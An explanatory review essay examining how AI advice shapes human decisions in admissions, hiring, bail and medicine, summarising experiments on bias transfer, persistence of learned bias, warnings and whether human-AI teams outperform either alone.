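Advice can also be arbitrary without being clearly wrong. Two models may be equally accurate overall but give the same person different scores, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If decision-makers follow the scores closely, the decision about that person may depend on which model the institution happened to choose.

Lee and colleagues tested this at a highly selective US university in 2022. They trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. In a test on past applicants, the models ranked a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one about 87% and 88% of the time. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each of 19,545 applicants, and the researchers randomly chose which model it came from. Deliberately showing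 officers a worse score would have been unethical, but neither model was clearly inferior.

The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73.2%). Showing the higher score raised these applicants' admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance (standard error 0.33). The effect didn't grow consistently with the gap between the two scores, and it didn't appear among applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

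The result is less conclusive than it may seem, because few applicants get in. Among applicants whose two scores differed, about 4.0% were admitted with the lower score and 4.4% with the higher one. Lee and colleagues can rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but an effect of that size would still raise an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter.

Applicants with higher displayed scores were more likely to get in, but this does not show that officers relied on the scores. The models used past decisions to predict the university's decisions, so the same relationship would appear even if nobody read the scores. Lee and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been small because officers gave the scores little weight, or because they generally relied on them but disregarded modest differences. Both explanations are consistent with the university presenting the score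 as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention and never using it as a cut-off.

If officers gave the scores little weight, arbitrary differences between models had little effect on their ratings, but the officers also gained little from the information the models had in common. Suppose an officer gives the score a weight of 0.1. Switching to a model that scores an applicant 2 points higher would raise the officer's rating by only 0.2 points. But if the officer underrates an applicant by 3 points and the score is exactly right, the advice corrects only 0.3 points of the error.

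A university could reduce this trade-off by showing the average of several models' scores. If the arbitrary parts of two models' scores are equally large and unrelated, averaging halves their variance and keeps the information the models share. Officers would then have reason to give the score more weight. Averaging would not remove a bias that both models learned from the same past decisions.

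## How an adviser's bias passes to the people it advises

An adviser passes on its bias only when people who would otherwise have shown less bias, or none, move towards its advice. For example, suppose an adviser rates one group 10 points too low. A recruiter who has no preference between the groups and gives the advice a weight of 0.4 will rate that group 4 points too low.

Suppose hiring software undervalues applicants who have taken a career break. A recruiter may reject an applicant because the software recommends it. After many such recommendations, she may also change her idea of a good candidate and mark down career breaks before she looks at the software's recommendation. Fixing the software stops her from copying its bias, but she may keep marking down career breaks on her own, even after her employer switches the software off.

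### Copying a biased shortlist

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 online participants in the United States screen applicants for 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified and had work histories that other people had rated as similarly good. Two of these four were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. All the candidates were men.

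Participants had no advice in the first round. In the next three, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models favoured white candidates when ranking CVs. The moderately biased AI then favoured either white candidates or the other group at that rate.

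The researchers dropped rounds in which a participant chose the unqualified candidate. They also dropped some rounds because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526 rounds. In each, the participant had chosen three of the four qualified candidates and so had to favour one group. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured white candidates.

| Advice | AI, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
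|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without advice, participants chose the two groups at about equal rates (the 41% and 54% for low-status jobs do not differ significantly). With advice, they matched the moderately biased AI's rates almost exactly and moved 70% to 80% of the way towards the severely biased AI's rates.

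People chose three of four candidates to interview, and without advice, white and non-white candidates each had about a 75% chance of being picked. When the AI severely favoured white candidates for a high-status job, each white candidate's chance rose to about 95% and each non-white candidate's fell to about 55%.

Advice that contradicted racial stereotypes was about as influential as advice that fitted them. A prejudiced recruiter who copies a fairer adviser could therefore make fairer decisions, and in some hiring studies advice did reduce an existing gap.

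Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status. Those who took it first made less stereotyped choices, with a shift of about 13% towards Black candidates for high-status jobs. This is weak evidence, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The shift did not detectably depend on the AI's advice, so the test may have made people favour these candidates in general without helping them resist it. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices.

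A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called its recommendations unimportant changed their choices by about 4 percentage points when severe bias fitted the stereotype, but by about 49 points when it went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotyped bias was easier to notice. But participants gave these opinions after the task, so some may have called the advice unimportant because they had noticed the bias and rejected it.

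### How far the hiring result generalises

These participants were not professional recruiters and faced no consequences for a bad choice. The candidates were also equally qualified, so the recommendation was often the only obvious reason to prefer one to another. As far as the participants knew, it could have reflected a real difference in quality. If the last place on a shortlist were a toss-up for three vacancies in ten, and the AI influenced only those, severe bias would raise the share of shortlists favouring white candidates from 50% to about 62%, rather than to 90%.

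Recruiters may also be more biased than these participants were before receiving any advice. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 field experiment in which CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A biased adviser would add less bias where recruiters already share its preference. A field test would help, but Aylin Caliskan, Wilson's senior co-author, told HRD that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible" (*Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*).

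An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre avoids several of these problems. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

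About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared when the fair model advised them and became a preference for men when the generic model did. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

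Participants did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But an adviser with weak influence can still reverse a small preference if its own bias is large. Suppose a professional rates women 2 points higher than equally good men, and the model rates men 20 points higher. If the final rating gives the model a weight of 0.15 and the professional 0.85, men end up 1.3 points ahead.

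A weight this low explains the fair model's effect less well. At a weight of 0.15, a model with no gender gap would reduce the professionals' preference for women only from 2 points to 1.7. Perhaps seeing the AI mark gender as "irrelevant" changed what the professionals thought should count, or perhaps the size of the effect was partly due to chance.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences. But agreement with the model does not by itself show that professionals followed its advice selectively, and their stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

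Rejecting the discriminatory advice could also cost them money. The generic model was about 91% accurate and the fair one about 85%, and most professionals would have earned more by always following either model than by making their own choices. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination, although EU law relies on such oversight as a safeguard.

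### Learning the adviser's standard

In both hiring experiments, people saw the advice before they chose, so copying could explain the results. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) recorded people's answers before showing them the AI's answer to the same question.

Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people called 53% of them sad. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. It called 65% of new sets sad, so the bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15.

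The bias grew because people's answers were noisy. The classifier had a 3-point bias when the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, but it classified every set as sad when they used random labels with the same bias. If people call a particular kind of set sad 52% of the time, a classifier that always gives the more likely answer will classify it as sad every time. A model that output the 52% instead would pass on the bias without enlarging it.

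Fifty new participants then worked with the classifier for 300 rounds. In each round they gave an answer, saw the classifier's, and could change their own. Before working with the classifier, they had called 49.9% of sets sad. While they worked with it, their first answers averaged 56.3% sad overall and 61.4% in the last block, about three-quarters of the way from their baseline to the classifier's 65%. They could not have copied these first answers, because they gave them before seeing the classifier's answer for that set.

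Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become significantly more biased. Those people called only about 55% of sets sad, so they had less bias to pass on. How the researchers described the classifier also mattered, since participants who were told it was a person called only 55.3% of sets sad in the last block.

An adviser's accuracy can pass to people in the same way as its bias. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Glickman and Sharot found that the two effects were equally large relative to each participant's baseline, although participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

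They also tested social stereotypes, using Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants became more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager after seeing such images, but not after seeing abstract patterns. The direction of the effect may vary between settings. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports both stronger and reversed stereotypes after people interacted with generative AI.

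*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that bias will compound as developers train each new model on decisions that the last one influenced. Glickman and Sharot's face experiment covers only one round of this loop. They did not train a second classifier on the answers of people who had learned from the first, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing, level off or shrink. No independent team appears to have replicated it yet. Where reliable outcomes exist, developers can weaken the loop by training on those instead of people's judgements.

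A model can also pass on a bias that people did not already have. According to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people. If recruiters learned this preference, applicants who wrote their own cover letters could lose out even at a firm that had stopped using AI.

### Bias after the AI is gone

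*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep an AI adviser's bias after the advice stops. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether invented tissue samples had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI classified 50 of 60 samples correctly but was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells. The task was easy enough that people without AI rarely made mistakes.

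In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without it. In later experiments, the researchers switched the AI off partway through. The table shows error rates on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. It includes results from a 2026 follow-up, where the AI always got samples with 60% dark cells wrong.

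| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2023 | AI in first phase | 35% | 18% |
| | Never had AI | 6% | 5% |
| Third, 2023 | AI in first phase | 37% | 33% |
| Third, 2026 | AI in first phase | 35% | 24% |
| | AI in first phase, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| | Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute also tested whether people who had just lost the AI had learned its bias or were only slow to start paying attention again. They added five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. Inattentive people should have split these fairly evenly. In the second experiment of 2023, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. The difference was larger in the third experiment, at 3.7 against 2.7. This suggests that some people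 had learned a new rule and were applying it to samples the AI had never assessed.

Practising alone first did not protect people. In the third experiment of 2023, half the participants did the task without AI before using it. Their error rate rose from 7% alone to 37% with the AI. Noticing mistakes wasn't enough either, since about 81% of all participants in this experiment said they had spotted errors in the AI's advice. Committing to an answer in every case may work better than practising alone first.

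The 2026 follow-up replicates the persistence of the bias, but it comes from the same two researchers and uses the same task. All these experiments tested people minutes after the AI was turned off, so they don't show whether a doctor would keep a bias for weeks, or lose it after learning the patients' true diagnoses.

### Warning people about the bias

Vicente and Matute (2026) designed the follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, mainly to test warnings. They told some participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In their second experiment, with 198 people, those who saw the warning made fewer errors overall on the samples that the AI got wrong.

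The third experiment, with 243 people, was less encouraging. While the AI was on, the warning made almost no difference. After the AI was turned off, people who had seen no warning still made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while those who had seen the warning did not. The researchers count this as a benefit of the warning, but the groups with and without it did not differ significantly from each other.

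The wording of a warning may matter. In the first experiment, with 175 students, error rates with the AI were 13% for those told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, 20% for those told that 80% were correct, and 29% for those told neither. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the advice phase. After the AI was turned off, the groups did not differ significantly.

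*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific warning. The researchers asked 48 Americans with no legal expertise to grant or deny parole in three ways: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of invented figures showing how biased the AI was and against which racial group. The recommendations favoured no group and were right exactly half the time, so participants had no group bias to copy.

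The researchers measured gaps in how participants treated men and women, and Black and white candidates. Compared with unassisted decisions, decisions made with charts had significantly smaller gaps by both sex and race in accuracy, in how often participants denied parole, and in how often they denied it to people who did not reoffend. The gap in how often they granted parole to people who did reoffend shrank significantly by sex but not by race. The gap in the share of denials that were correct did not shrink significantly by either sex or race.

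These reductions may be an artefact of the number of cases in each condition. Participants judged 8 cases alone, 16 with plain recommendations and 32 with charts. The researchers measured the size of each participant's accuracy gap regardless of its direction, so chance alone produces larger gaps when there are fewer cases. Someone who was 60% accurate for every group would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The observed gaps were 27, 17 and 11 points by race and 24, 17 and 11 by sex. Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which the different numbers of cases had no significant effect, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Giving participants the same number of cases in each condition would show whether the reductions are real.

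The charts did not significantly reduce automation bias, which Daish and colleagues measured as how often participants agreed with the AI, whether or not it was right. Participants agreed with 59% of plain recommendations and 57% of those with charts. Someone who ignored the recommendations would still have agreed with about half of them, so participants relied little on the AI even without charts, and the charts had little reliance to reduce.

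## When advice offsets the decision-maker's own bias

People who move towards a biased adviser take on some of its bias, so biased people who move towards a fairer adviser should lose some of theirs. This argument for AI advice has three premises: people's decisions are biased or inconsistent, the adviser is less so on the same cases, and people move towards the adviser. If all three are true, assisted decisions should usually be better than unassisted ones, though not always, because people may move in some cases and not in others. For example, Albright found that when Kentucky judges moved towards a lenient recommendation, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants.

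Many studies that seem to support the argument compare AI with people. This comparison tests only the first two premises, not whether people would follow the AI's advice.

The first premise has good support in bail decisions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) found in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from the release decisions, not from differences in the risk of misconduct. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

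### A simulated replacement for bail judges

Kleinberg and colleagues made the classic case for the second premise in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained an algorithm on past New York City cases to predict who would miss court if released, then simulated a rule that released the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. With the same number of people in jail, the rule would have reduced crime, which in their usage mainly means missing court, by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

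Judges made their worst mistakes with the riskiest defendants. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, judges released about half of the people whom an algorithm placed in the top 1% for risk. People in this group missed court at 3.6 times the overall rate. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm, which did not use race or ethnicity, could reduce crime and racial disparities at the same time.

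One of the simulation's three assumptions is that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges released. The researchers also ran a check that avoids most of this guesswork. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The algorithm picks ten of the lenient judges' 90 to jail, and the researchers compare the remaining 80 with the strict judges' 80. All of these defendants were released, so the researchers know how they behaved. The check still assumes that lenient and strict judges receive similar cases and are about equally good at using information the algorithm lacks.

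Another assumption is that judges want only to prevent the outcome the algorithm predicts. If a judge released a mother for her children's sake and she then missed court, the simulation would count the release as a mistake.

Finally, the simulated rule makes every decision, so the simulation does not test the third premise. If judges followed the algorithm in a random half of cases and ignored it in the rest, the largest reduction in crime would be about 12% instead of 24.7%. It could be even smaller if they ignored it mainly when they were most mistaken. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges saw risk scores, and most still did worse than the algorithm would have done alone.

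### Learning from inconsistent people

Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes how an algorithm can become less biased than the people in its training data, provided those people are inconsistent. This counters one objection to the second premise, which is that an adviser trained on people's decisions should be as biased as they are. The objection is still serious for a formula that only imitates an expert.

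Suppose recruiters usually reject self-taught programmers but occasionally interview one for no particular reason. If those applicants do well, an algorithm trained on interview results can learn that the usual rejections were mistakes. If recruiters always rejected such applicants, the algorithm would have no interview results to learn this from. Noise in past decisions, though normally a fault, can therefore make those decisions more useful as training data.

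In Cowgill's model, enough noise can even overcome bias in how people grade the results, as when interviewers mark down self-taught programmers. But removing the bias completely requires extreme conditions, and Cowgill expects algorithms of this kind only to reduce it.

### Evaluators who see a name and an AI score

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) tested AI-assisted decisions directly. They advertised a real web developer job and recruited 507 people who work in the US tech sector, most with hiring experience, to evaluate the applicants. Each evaluator rated two men and two women from 0 to 100, knowing that the ratings would affect who advanced.

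All the evaluators saw written interview answers and a short profile. One group also saw first names, another saw first names and a score from a commercial AI tool, and a third saw neither. Evaluators who saw names but no scores rated men at 74.5 on average and women at 71.6. Among evaluators who saw neither, the averages differed by 0.2 points, so the gap seems to have come from knowing the applicant's gender. With both names and AI scores, men led by 1.1 points, which could easily be chance.

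Partial averaging is enough to explain the smaller gap. The AI tool was a harsh marker, with an average score of 31, and evaluators who saw its scores gave an average rating of 56 instead of 73. That shift implies a weight of advice of about 0.4. The tool also rated women about 2 points higher than men. With a constant weight, the expected lead for men is therefore

$$0.6\times 2.9 + 0.4\times(-2)\approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

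which is close to the 1.1 that Avery and colleagues observed.

The evidence that the scores reduced the gap is not strong, because only one of four comparisons showed a significant change. A gap can be significant in one group and not in another by chance, and the change in the average gap was not significant (p = 0.22). Nor were the changes at the 50th and 75th percentiles of ratings. The change was significant at the 90th percentile, where women gained 6.6 points relative to men (p = 0.02), and the top of the distribution matters most to an employer choosing whom to hire.

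The results by type of evaluator are more persuasive. About 40% of evaluators said that men were generally better at web development. These evaluators rated women 5.6 points lower than men without AI scores, but only 0.6 points lower with them. Other evaluators showed no significant gap in either case. We would expect this pattern if the scores offset prejudice. However, Avery and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and they asked about these beliefs after the evaluators had seen the scores, which may have affected the answers.

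The experiment also can't show whether the ratings became more accurate, because nobody measured how good the applicants were at the job. The middle half of ratings ran from 64 to 85 without AI scores and from 37 to 77 with them. The wider spread may mean that evaluators distinguished better between strong and weak applicants, or that the scores added noise. An employer that only wanted to remove the gender gap could have hidden applicants' names, although gender is harder to hide in an interview.

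### Recruiters and AI scoring the same interviews

The next experiment compares AI with people, so it bears on the first two premises. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three tech jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool independently scored the recorded interviews of 1,019 applicants. The AI read only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings.

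| | All scored applicants | Recruiters' top quarter | AI's top quarter | AI's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% | 42% |
| Underrepresented racial minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% | 42% |

The recruiters gave so many identical scores that their top tenth was the same as their top quarter. Underrepresented minorities here are mostly Black and Hispanic applicants.

The AI would have shortlisted more women and minority applicants than the recruiters did, but this doesn't prove its scores were less biased. The recruiters' shortlist was closer to the make-up of all the applicants. The AI was right to favour women if they gave better interviews on average, but otherwise it may have been biased against men.

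Avery and colleagues therefore used LinkedIn to check what had happened to the applicants about a year later. Applicants whom the AI scored one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. Among applicants who had been unemployed, those scored one standard deviation higher were more likely to have found work, by 7.9 points for the AI's scores and 1.2 points for the recruiters'.

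The AI's scores explained about 2% of the variation in who got a new job or role, and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6%, so neither was a good predictor. When the researchers put both scores in the same analysis, the difference between them was significant only at the 10% level. Getting a job is also an imperfect measure of how well someone can do it, especially if other employers use the same AI tool to decide whom to hire.

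Recruiters' scores for an applicant's first answer correlated above 0.8 with their scores for each later answer, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. Avery and colleagues interpret this as anchoring on the first answer. The recruiters' later scores also added almost nothing to predictions of who got a new job, whereas each further AI score improved them. This suggests that the high correlation doesn't arise only because applicants who are good at one question are also good at the others. Randomizing the question order would be a better test, because the anchor should move to whichever question came first.

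The recruiters' scores also varied with the time of day, even though they saw applicants in random order. Scores were lowest in the late morning, rose around midday and rose again in the evening. They also became less predictive as the day went on. Nearly half of the scores were between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to tell good applicants from very good ones.

Some of the AI's advantage may come from combining many people's judgements. Its developers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so it could learn what those experts' ratings had in common and ignore one person's errors. Most applicants in the experiment had a score from only one recruiter. An average of several recruiters' scores would have been harder for the AI to beat, but would have cost more.

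Showing these AI scores to the recruiters might have improved their decisions, but the experiment didn't test this because the recruiters didn't know an AI was also scoring the applicants. A trial could show the AI's scores to randomly chosen recruiters and measure whether their final ratings predicted employment better than other recruiters' ratings did.

### Applicants who never reach the evaluator

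A fairer evaluator can't help applicants who drop out before being evaluated. In the 2026 experiment, Avery and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. Of those with no interview, 85% clicked a link to say they were still interested. By comparison, 68% of those assigned a live interview stayed in the process, and only 40% of those assigned a recorded one did. Graduates were about as likely as other applicants to drop out of the recorded interviews, so the dropouts were not just weak applicants.

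Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, and the share of men among the remaining applicants was about 5 points higher than in the no-interview group. The main problem seems to have been the recording rather than the AI. Applicants who expected the AI to score them were only 3 points less likely to continue than those who expected a person, and that difference was not significant.

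In a separate experiment with 606 people who had similar skills, participants thought recorded interviews were less fair than live ones. They also guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants to a recorded interview, compared with 21% for a live one, so they expected more competition. An employer might therefore lose fewer applicants if it invited fewer people and told them so.

In the 2024 paper's experiment, 726 applicants had to give written answers, and the researchers told some that an AI would assess them and others that a hiring team would. Completion was higher among women told to expect AI (69%, against 52% for a hiring team) but lower among men (48%, against 60%). The 2026 experiment was more than three times as large and found no significant difference between men's and women's reactions to AI scoring. The earlier effect may depend on the written format, or attitudes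 to AI may have changed. The earlier effect may also have been partly due to chance.

This tool works only from transcripts, so an employer could hold live interviews instead of recorded ones and have the AI score what applicants said. That would avoid the large loss of applicants, but it would give up most of the savings that make recorded interviews attractive.

### An AI that asks the questions

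An AI can also affect human decisions without giving advice. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters reviewed each applicant's interview and standardized test, then decided whom to hire.

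The AI changed the evidence that the recruiters saw, but it did not score or recommend applicants. A recruiter can disregard a score, but if an interviewer never asks about an applicant's experience, the recruiter may have to decide without knowing about it. A prejudiced interviewer can leave similar gaps, for example by ending conversations early with people he dislikes. An AI interviewer could prevent this, but the recruiter could still be prejudiced when reading the transcript.

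Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Among those who accepted an offer, the AI group were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month, so recruiters do not seem to have simply lowered their standards.

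*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, puts the number of applications in the main comparison at 53,660. That is enough to detect small effects, but they all come from one recruitment firm and one kind of job. (After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm.)

In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute the gains mainly to consistency. When many people conduct interviews, differences between interviewers add noise to recruiters' information about applicants. The AI's interviews were more structured and consistent, though it still adapted its questions to each person. Jabarian and Henkel also report that the people hired were no less productive.

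Another possible explanation is that recruiters judge applicants differently when they have only a record of the conversation. Recruiters reviewed human interviews only if they had conducted them, so the experiment changed both who asked the questions and whether the decision-maker had spoken to the applicant. Asking recruiters to evaluate interviews their colleagues had conducted would separate the two effects.

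In a survey, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human group (p = 0.02). This difference is encouraging, but the survey measures only what applicants noticed, and they could not see whether a recruiter treated them unfairly while reading the transcript. Comparing job offers to men and women with similar test scores in each group would show more directly whether the AI reduced bias in hiring.

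Applicants tolerated this AI much better than the American applicants tolerated recorded interviews. When they had a choice, 78% chose it. However, 5% of those it interviewed ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems. One possible reason for the difference is that talking to an AI that can respond feels more like a normal interview than talking to a camera does, but the jobs and countries were also different.

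### Two patients with the same chest pain

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) measured physicians' decisions before and after AI advice. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment. After each answer, they received advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer.

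| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

The physicians started out more accurate for the Black woman, the opposite of the bias an earlier study had found with the same videos. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching them. Because the physicians showed no initial bias against the Black woman, the trial could not test whether advice corrects such a bias.

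Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice improved accuracy without introducing or worsening bias. It also left the gap of about 15 points between the two groups' error rates almost unchanged. The error rate fell by about a third, from 53% to 35%, among physicians who saw the white man, and by nearly half, from 37% to 20%, among those who saw the woman. If the advice had corrected the same share of mistakes in both groups, the gap would have shrunk, because physicians who saw the white man had more mistakes to correct.

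With 25 physicians in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the apparent stability of the gap. If the physicians' improvements had a standard deviation of 0.7 questions, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups' improvements would be about 0.4 questions, or 10 percentage points. An observed change of zero would then be consistent with advice that cut the 15-point gap to 5 points or widened it to 25. Halving the margin of error would take about 200 physicians in total.

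Including more physicians would not fix all of the trial's limitations. It used one medical case and two actors, who differed in race, sex, and perhaps how convincing they were. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second chance. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review that discusses the trial, describes AI's role in reducing physician bias as uncertain, which seems right.

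### More accurate doctors and a wider gap

A larger medical experiment found that advice can improve accuracy for everyone and still increase a disparity. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Without advice, the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary-care physicians 19%. Both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

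The researchers had designed an AI to perform similarly across skin tones, and they then showed its suggestions to physicians. Accuracy rose by more than a third in both groups of physicians. But among the primary-care physicians, the accuracy gap between light and dark skin grew, even though all three premises seem to have been true: the physicians' accuracy already differed by skin tone, the AI was fairer, and the physicians moved towards its suggestions.

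The argument can fail in this way if doctors are better at recognising a correct suggestion on light skin. Suppose a doctor working alone identifies 21% of diseases on light skin and 17% on dark skin, and the AI suggests the right answer in half of the cases the doctor would have missed. If the doctor accepts those suggestions 50% of the time for light skin and 40% of the time for dark skin, accuracy rises to about 41% and 34%, and the gap grows from 4 points to 7. If the AI were always right and the doctor accepted its suggestions at the same rates, accuracy would reach about 61% and 50%, with a gap of about 10 points.

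## When a person and an AI together beat either alone

Complementarity means that a person and an AI make better decisions together than either does alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' top three diagnoses included the right one in 65% of consultations without the AI and 75% with it. The physicians did better with the AI, but the AI might have done better still without them. The result shows complementarity only if the AI's own list included the right diagnosis in less than 75% of consultations.

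An institution that must keep a person in charge, perhaps for legal reasons, may be satisfied if AI advice improves that person's decisions. An institution that is free to choose should also ask whether the person and the AI together decide better than either alone. If they don't, the better of the two would do at least as well alone.

A person and an AI together can be less biased than either alone, as well as more accurate. In Allegheny County, for example, the racial gap in child-protection investigations was smaller when workers decided with the screening tool's help than when either the workers or the tool decided alone. But most studies that compare all three arrangements measure only accuracy.

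### Choosing the right side of a disagreement

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly in 80% of cases and a person does so in 70%, and their errors are independent.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 56% | 24% |
| AI wrong | 14% | 6% |

The person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases and disagree in 38%. If the person sees the AI's answer and settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the person will be right in 56% + 19% = 75% of cases, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The AI is right in 24 of every 38 disagreements, so to beat it, the person must pick the right answer in more than 63% of them.

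A person who always sides with the AI will be right in 63% of their disagreements with it. To do better in a yes-or-no task, they must sometimes override the AI, and more than half of those overrides must be correct. Their own answer is right in only 37% of disagreements, so confidence in it isn't enough. They need some way to tell when they are likely to be right, and most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have lacked one.

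A person who always chose correctly when they and the AI disagreed would be right in 94% of cases. That maximum is lower if the person and the AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If both were wrong in 15% of cases instead of 6%, the maximum would be 85%, and the person would have to choose correctly in more than 75% of disagreements to beat the AI.

### Results from hundreds of experiments

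In most experiments, people don't choose well enough between their own judgment and the AI's advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

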